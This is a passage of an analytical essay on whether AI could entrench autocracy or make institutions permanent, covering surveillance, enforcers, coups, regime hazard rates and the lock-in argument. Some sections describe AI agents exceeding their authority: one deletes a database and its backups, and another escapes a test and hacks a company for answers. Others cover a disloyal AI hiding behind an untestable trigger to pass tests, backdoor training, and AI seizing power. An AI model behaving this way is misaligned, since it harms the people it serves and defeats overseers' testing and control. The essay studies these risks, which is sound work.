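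American measures in 2026 covered only part of this. In April the White House budget office published a list of 3,611 ways in which federal agencies were using AI or planned to (Sanders and Schneier 2026, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*). The list helps the public see where the government uses AI, but not whose orders a system would follow in a crisis. In June the government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. The order shows that a government can restrict dangerous systems quickly, but also how easily one authority could decide who has access, a power the coup report recommends dividing.

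China has gone further in making companies disclose how their algorithms work. Since 2022, as Anastasopoulos and Lian explain, large platforms have had to give the central government details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, and to update those details when the systems change. But an audit whose results go only to the ruler can help him find loyalties other people have hidden in the systems without preventing him from installing his own.

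### The United States since 2025

The United States is a useful case because its government has pooled data and adopted AI quickly while courts and elections still operate. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give designated federal officials full access to their unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing them. The next month, the tax agency agreed to help immigration officers find people they wanted to deport. The agreement went ahead even though the agency's acting head announced her resignation.

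Immigration officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the tax agency supplied around 47,000. In November a federal judge ruled preliminarily that the agency had probably broken the law and halted further sharing under that policy. The government did not need advanced AI to use tax records for a purpose that many taxpayers had not expected. An official who objected could not prevent it, but a court could at least interrupt it.

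The evidence that AI has replaced federal officials is much weaker. The list of 3,611 AI uses is 70% longer than the one from the last year of the Biden administration, but it includes plans as well as working systems, and its entries can range from trivial uses to ones that affect millions of people. The federal civilian workforce shrank by more than 200,000 during 2025, mostly because people resigned or retired amid pressure to cut staff. AI may take over some of their work, but the cuts do not show that it was able to do so.

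Companies that supply AI can also refuse to let governments use it for some purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and the same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying that it contained similar limits. Anthropic went to court over the declaration. A supplier's refusal does restrain a government, but probably only weakly when several companies sell similar products and one of them may accept looser terms.

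It is harder to say whether people have become more obedient. In *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech*, Schneier and Penney (2026) point out that American campuses have gone quiet even though young people have turned against the president. They link the silence to lawsuits, arrests and deportations, but acknowledge reports of other causes, including apathy. Off campus, millions joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against Trump in 2025, so fear of pooled data had not generally kept Americans from protesting.

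Woodhouse explains in *Authoritarianism as an Operating System* that the government's real power is hard to measure because most people in a peaceful democracy obey the law without testing how well the state could force them to. AI might have greatly increased the government's capacity for coercion, and no one could tell until the government tried to use it. That is a reason for caution, but it also means that warnings about an American autocracy run by AI are still predictions.

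### Seeing is not enforcing

Han Zhang pointed out, about protest in China, that surveillance prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that however much autocrats can see, the people who carry out their coercion can shirk, disobey or change sides. The title borrows the delivery industry's term for the last stretch to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive.

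Two recent Russian cases show how much human work can follow after the state identifies someone. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes Sonya, a 15-year-old who was sentenced to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. Yuri, a pensioner identified from camera footage, had his freedom restricted for three years for writing "No to War" on buildings. Police, prosecutors and judges had to spend time on both cases, and they could not do the same for millions of people at once.

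Bencherif (2026), in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, replies that rulers who use surveillance rarely need to punish anyone, because people who know they are being watched mostly restrain themselves. He cites a study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. The same study found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime, which is a problem for his argument, because if being watched were enough, thieves should have been deterred too. Cameras may deter open politics more easily than theft, since a thief can hide his face and run while an opposition party has to attract attention. Still, cameras will only frighten people who think the police might come.

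#### Iran, 2022 to 2026

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras that used AI to detect women without the compulsory hijab. The Insider reports that Russia also shared technology with an Iranian mobile operator so that Iran could build its own version of SORM, the Russian system that records calls, messages and browsing. Despite this surveillance, many women continued to appear in public with their hair uncovered.

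In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting the collapse of the currency, and the protests spread across the country. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people in all 31 provinces took part, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The government cut off the internet on 8 January, and security forces fired live ammunition at crowds.

Estimates of the death toll differ enormously. The government acknowledged just over 3,000 deaths, and the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed about 7,000 by February. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the total may have exceeded 30,000. The internet shutdown made independent counting very difficult, but even the government's figure would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protesters in decades.

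The cameras clearly did not stop people from protesting. They may have helped the police find protesters afterwards, but the regime survived the protests through violence, as Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude. The government probably also saw less of what people were doing after it cut off the internet. The case therefore strongly supports Lian's claim that surveillance cannot replace enforcement.

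It gives much less reason to hope that enforcers will refuse orders. Thousands of armed men obeyed orders to shoot, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that foreign Shia militias joined them. Foreigners have fewer relatives in the crowd and less to fear from its anger, so bringing them in gives a ruler some of the advantages he might get from machines. Automation adds little where a regime already has enough people willing to kill for it. Automation would have made more difference in Leipzig in October 1989, where the security forces let the march go ahead.

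### New people to depend on

A ruler with automated forces would still need engineers to keep them running. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) compares these engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected emperors but also helped to remove them. He points out that the guard could replace Nero in 68 CE by abandoning him, without having to kill him. Engineers could similarly delay a warning by a few hours or let a camera network fail on the night of a coup.

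In the example of the ten brigades, suppose there is a 10% chance that engineers switch off all the machines. A ruler who had automated six brigades would then have enough force 90% of the time, compared with 38% when he relied entirely on soldiers. He would still be much safer, but his survival would depend on dozens of hard-to-replace engineers instead of thousands of easily replaced soldiers. Russia's government seems to value its technology workers. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, it offered them cheaper mortgages and exemptions from military service.

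Most autocracies cannot build the best AI, so they must rent it. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's largest data centre. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local allies to plot with. The Byzantine emperors had Scandinavians, and Bahrain has staffed its police largely with Pakistanis. But American AI companies, unlike the Scandinavian guards, answer to a powerful foreign government. The American restrictions of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off access to AI without warning. Renting AI could therefore protect a ruler from his own officers but leave him dependent on another state.

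#### Could the ruler come to depend on the AI itself?

Harari, who argued in 2018 that AI would give dictatorships an advantage, also sees a danger for dictators. In his 2024 book *Nexus* he imagines one who is woken before dawn by a warning from his security algorithm that the defence minister is planning a coup. The algorithm can have the minister killed if the dictator approves. He risks killing an innocent ally if he trusts the warning, and being dead by evening if he doesn't. Harari compares the dictator to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who let the commander of his guard control what he heard and whom he saw until the commander was close to ruling in his place.

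An error by the algorithm would be enough to make this dangerous, even if it had no ambitions of its own. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026. One deleted a company's database and all its backups, and an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to get the answers. Neither was trying to rule anyone, but if a government gave similar agents control of its police, fewer people would be in a position to stop them.

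A comment on the forum LessWrong about *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who try to seize power with AI would have to trust it to act for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. A successful human coup might therefore leave an unreliable AI better placed to take power for itself.

### When a safer ruler means weaker institutions

The same technology can protect a ruler or strengthen a public institution, depending on who may use it against whom. China's "Zero Trust" system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. An independent court or auditor could use such a system to make the civil service more honest, but a ruler could use it to remove rivals and leave his friends alone. According to Gunitsky, the officials being monitored pressured the government, and local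 authorities began to abandon the system in 2019. This resistance protected corrupt officials, but it also showed that people inside the state could still block a tool they disliked.

Automation would make that kind of resistance harder, whether its aims were good or bad. A judge who disagrees with the government can write a dissent, resign or rule against it. If the executive chose and updated the software that decided cases, courts might become faster and more consistent but lose the power to restrain the government. Like Venezuela's enlarged supreme court, they would still exist, and a ruler with little to fear from them might stay in power longer.

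Replacing people with machines could also make rulers more vulnerable to coups, because people can refuse the plotters' orders. When plotters tried to take power from Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Machines that obeyed whoever held the right passwords would have attacked. A ruler could guard against this by requiring several independent officials to approve any use of force, but he would then need their cooperation again.

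## Whether AI-enabled control could become permanent

Past regimes have ended from five main causes, often in combination. AI might weaken each of these causes, but a regime could be expected to last thousands of years only if AI almost eliminated all five.

| Cause | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's death and the succession | The Qin empire fell within about three years of the First Emperor's death | An AI could keep pursuing a dead leader's goals |
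| Splits among leaders | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | Automated forces might refuse to join a mutiny |
| Revolt | Protesters drove out Ben Ali in Tunisia in 2011 | Surveillance could find organisers early |
| Foreign defeat | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | Better weapons could defeat every rival |
| Changing beliefs | Soviet leaders lost faith in their own system | An AI's goals could stay the same |

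### Were totalitarian regimes short-lived by nature or by luck?

The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy.

He thinks most of these regimes could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy than the one that destroyed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while millions starved. Their systems softened only when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

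If the main threat to a regime comes from its own officials, better surveillance of ordinary people would do little to make it last. Caplan points out that after Stalin's death the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime came from officials who hid their doubts and rose to the top. He therefore worried more about technologies that could expose or prevent private doubt, such as brain scans and genetic engineering, and about drugs that might keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

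A loyalty test can only detect disloyalty that already exists, so even a perfect one might have missed Gorbachev, who meant to revive the Soviet system.

Contact with richer, freer countries also makes officials doubt their own system. A regime can prevent this by isolating itself, but it then learns little from abroad and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can easily remove it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no richer country for its officials to envy and no rival to exploit its stagnation. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was.

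North Korea fits only part of this argument. It has shut itself off for decades, but the far richer South has not overwhelmed it, perhaps because the North has nuclear weapons and Chinese support.

The evidence is mixed on whether ending ageing would keep dictators in power much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that it would give the average dictator only four more years in power. Most dictators lose power before old age can kill them. But the average is a poor guide to the few who, like Stalin and Mao, were secure until they died, and who would gain most from a longer life.

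### How low would the yearly risk have to be?

A regime has an even chance of lasting a given time only if its yearly hazard rate is no higher than the following:

| Time | Highest yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 10,000 years | 0.007% |
| 1 million years | 0.00007% |

The average dictatorship had a 3.7% chance of falling each year between 2001 and 2017. To have a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, such a regime would have to reduce that annual risk by a factor of more than 50.

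AI could remove most causes of a regime's collapse and still leave it far from permanent. For example, it might prevent every revolt but leave the succession unsettled. Suppose each of the five causes of collapse has a 0.7% chance of ending a regime in a given year. The regime would then have an even chance of collapsing within about 20 years. If AI completely removed four of the causes, that period would rise to only about 100 years, because the fifth would be as dangerous as before.

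However, the hazard rate could fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that rulers could start with a system stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to make it more secure. If the hazard rate were 1% a year in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the regime would have about an 82% chance of never falling. There might also be no single moment when people could see that change was becoming impossible.

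This works only if the improvements never stop. If some danger that nobody can remove keeps the hazard rate from falling below 0.01% a year, the regime's half-life cannot exceed about 7,000 years.

### The lock-in argument

Finnveden and his co-authors give the most detailed case that AI could make permanent rule possible. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has three steps:

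1. AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals without error.
2. AI systems could carry out those goals faithfully.
3. An institution that began with most of the world's economic and military power could prevent anything from disrupting it.

"Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" concludes that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Those goals could be almost anything, including a religion, a ban on certain weapons or the wishes of one family.

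Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They do not argue that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, or that many people would choose to bind themselves so tightly. They are confident about the first and third steps but less sure of the second, which depends on making AI reliably pursue its makers' goals, something nobody yet knows how to do.

### Could AI preserve a ruler's goals?

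Written instructions leave many questions unanswered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology invented last year. An institution's founders could instead spend years discussing borderline cases with an AI, which the institution could then store and consult centuries later.

Storing the data is the easy part, because computers can keep several copies, compare them and repair any that have changed. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

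Copies can also vote on decisions. Suppose an AI makes one decision a year on which the regime's survival depends, and gets it wrong 1% of the time. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03%. The table shows how much difference this makes over 1,000 years.

| Arrangement | Chance of a fatal error each year | Chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years |
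|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 0.004% |
| Three independent copies | 0.03% | 74% |
| Five independent copies | 0.001% | 99% |
| Five copies with a shared flaw that makes them all wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 37% |

In the last row, each copy is still wrong only 1% of the time, but adding more copies would barely help, because the shared flaw would make them all fail at once about every 1,000 years, no matter how many there were.

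It is reasonable to assume that damage to computer chips in different buildings is independent, but not that copies of an AI make independent errors of judgment, since even language models from different companies often share errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each copy the evidence in a different order and letting the copies argue. That could correct mistakes caused by the order of the evidence, but not a misunderstanding that every copy learned from the founders.

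#### What would the goals mean in a changed world?

Even a perfect record of what the founders wanted can become ambiguous. If they told an AI to preserve democracy, and centuries later people could make conscious digital copies of themselves, the AI would have to decide whether someone with 1,000 copies should get 1,000 extra votes. The founders may never have considered this, and might have disagreed about it if they had.

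The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it. But the fresh copy would first need to learn what had changed, and whoever explained this could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues again suggest using several copies and several explanations. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and avoid the question in future.

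Finnveden and his co-authors accept that institutions willing to keep thinking about their values might all end up with similar ones. In that case, only institutions that refused to reconsider their values could lock in whatever values they liked. Taken far enough, this refusal would mean banning philosophy, or any invention that raised difficult questions. A regime that refused in this way might stay faithful to its founders, but it would be deliberately rigid.

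### Could AI carry out the goals faithfully?

Unlike a dictator's soldiers and officials, AI might have no ambitions of its own. Its makers could also test it in thousands of simulated crises, inspect its internal workings and restore an earlier version if it changed.

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the loyalty problem than today's AI companies do. It would need only AI of roughly human ability, so it would not have to control systems much cleverer than their supervisors. It could also use slow and expensive safety checks, because it could forbid anyone else to build a faster system without them.

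The institution would gain these advantages only after it had won. Until then, competition would push its builders to use AI before they understood it, and AI agents had already exceeded their authority by 2026. If a disloyal AI took power during this period, its control might still be permanent, but no human would be in charge.

A disloyal AI might also pass every test by waiting for a trigger that its testers could not imitate. For example, it could behave well until it saw the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, which it could easily recognise even though no tester could produce it. This trigger would be harder to test for than the one Anthropic used when it trained models to insert security flaws if the prompt gave a particular year.

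The proposed defence is to watch the AI especially closely whenever it receives such an unusual input, and to look inside it for signs of a hidden plan. That could work if people, or AI systems they trusted, could reliably read an AI's intentions. Finnveden and colleagues think a determined institution could probably develop AI transparent enough for this, but they admit they cannot identify and exclude every way an AI's goals might drift.

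#### Would people eventually outwit it?

An evolutionary psychologist objects in the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* that oppressed people would keep trying new ways to resist, and over many generations evolution would favour those who were better at it. An AI with fixed values would be vulnerable to this resistance. An AI that could change its values might keep up, but its goals could then change too, so its rule would not be permanent in the relevant sense.

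The objection is weaker if an AI can change its methods without changing its goals. A chess program can learn new openings and still try to win. But a general AI might not keep the two so separate. People's values seem to depend partly on their habits and beliefs, so learning about the world can change what they want, and the same could be true of AI.

One person in the discussion replied that a regime could use genetic engineering to make people more docile, and another said that AI might improve too quickly for human evolution to matter. Biological evolution is probably too slow to threaten a competent AI within a few centuries, but culture changes much faster. People can invent a new form of protest in an afternoon, such as holding up blank sheets of paper, as protesters did in China, and an AI would have to respond without coming to share the protesters' views.

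### Could anything disrupt it from outside?

The third step begins with an institution that has already defeated its rivals or persuaded them to join it. No state is close to that position. A country that used AI to control its own people would still have to survive competition, war and the example of happier countries abroad.

A country might gain dominance by getting far ahead in AI and forcing the others to submit. Caplan doubted this, arguing that modern communications would make it very hard for one country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Rivals might also attack before the leader's advantage became decisive. But AI that speeds up its own development could let a small lead grow quickly, a possibility Caplan did not discuss.

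States might instead create a central authority by agreement. Governments that don't trust one another's promises could design an AI to enforce a compromise and give it the weapons to do so. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this might make a settlement possible where treaties fail. The states would have to trust that none of them had tampered with the AI.

A world authority would have no foreign enemies, but its own regions could become rivals. Provincial governors have often broken away from empires. Loyal AI administrators might prevent this, so the reply that a world authority has no rivals depends on the second step as well as the third.

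#### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI to watch each person continuously. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people this way would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output.

Cost looks like a temporary obstacle. The price would have to fall about 700-fold for the system to cost 1% of world output. Past estimates of how quickly computing gets cheaper range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so this would take between 11 and 37 years if one of those rates continued.

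Much less surveillance might be enough to make control permanent. If the institution did not depend on human soldiers or workers, it could ignore most complaints and concentrate on stopping people from building devastating weapons, creating a rival power or escaping into space. People might then be free to criticise the institution, even though they had no means of changing it.

#### Disasters and stagnation

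Natural disasters seem unlikely to end an AI-enabled regime. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If nothing else could end a regime, that rate would give it a half-life of almost 700,000 years. An AI-run institution could be even more robust, because it wouldn't need crops or human workers and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

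Unforeseen dangers are harder to assess because nobody can list them in advance. Finnveden and colleagues are especially unsure about cybersecurity. If control were centralised, a hack might disable the whole system instead of causing only the local problem it would in a divided world.

A world government could stop most technological change to reduce surprises. Caplan argues that avoiding all change is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only changes that threaten the regime. But the government would then have only the tools it started with. If a new disease began killing its people, or someone discovered an old flaw in its software, it would have to resume research and accept the risks it had tried to avoid.

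Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth than for trillions of years in space. A regime that refused to develop technology might never leave Earth, which will eventually become uninhabitable. One that did leave might meet a more powerful alien civilisation. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

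The argument makes a long-lived AI regime more plausible than it would seem from history alone, because it shows how each familiar cause of collapse might be removed. But the steps depend on one another, since reliable AI would help to interpret the goals, police the population and hold the regions together. If the AI stopped being loyal, all of them could fail at once.

### How likely is it?

Published estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism rest mostly on judgment. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from an organisation that gives career advice, multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

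- There is a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible.
- If it does, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group will try to achieve it.
- If they try, there is a 5% chance that they will succeed.

The result is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. Doubling each of the three guesses would raise it to 2.5%, and halving each would lower it to 0.04%.

The 5% estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist. The researcher David Althaus gives a considerably higher probability and suggests that he may disagree about this resistance. However, he doesn't give a number, and he is considering a broader outcome, in which a totalitarian regime controls a significant part of humanity's future rather than the whole world.

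Althaus quotes the article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the current figure. He was probably quoting an earlier version, since 80,000 Hours says it updated the article after receiving feedback. If so, the size of the change shows how little the evidence narrows the estimate.

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He explained how his estimate would change under different assumptions.

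| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

His estimate depends far more on world government than on technology. Going from many countries to one raises the probability 250-fold, while a change in who controls genetic screening raises it about threefold. His numbers also imply that he gave world government at most a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% is already the full 5%.

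If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would be about 0.5% per century, close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. The agreement means little because 80,000 Hours also counts cases in which a dictatorship permanently controls one large country, and its estimate is not independent, since it cites both Caplan and *AGI and Lock-in*. Caplan also wrote before modern AI and did not consider a machine that could succeed a dictator.

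These numbers are mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who expects one country to win the AI race easily should put the risk well above 0.3%, while someone who thinks AI can never be reliably loyal should put the risk of permanent human dictatorship much lower.

### Could lock-in protect good institutions?

The same methods could preserve courts, elections or basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in. If a democracy has even a small, constant chance each year of voting to abolish itself, it will eventually do so.

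But people can be wrong about which institutions are good. According to 80,000 Hours, every country before 1849 was an autocracy by the standards of V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, because of limits on who could vote. If reformers in 1840 had made the best constitution of their day permanent, they would have denied the vote to most of the people who have it now. Today's best institutions may have faults that are just as hard for us to see.

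Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that allows change only through processes its founders approve, such as voting or moral reflection. People could then correct mistakes, provided that votes remained free and the AI obeyed the results. The institution would also need an authority strong enough to defeat anyone who tried to change the rules by other means. If that authority were corrupted, or had misunderstood its instructions from the start, citizens could still vote against it but could not remove it.
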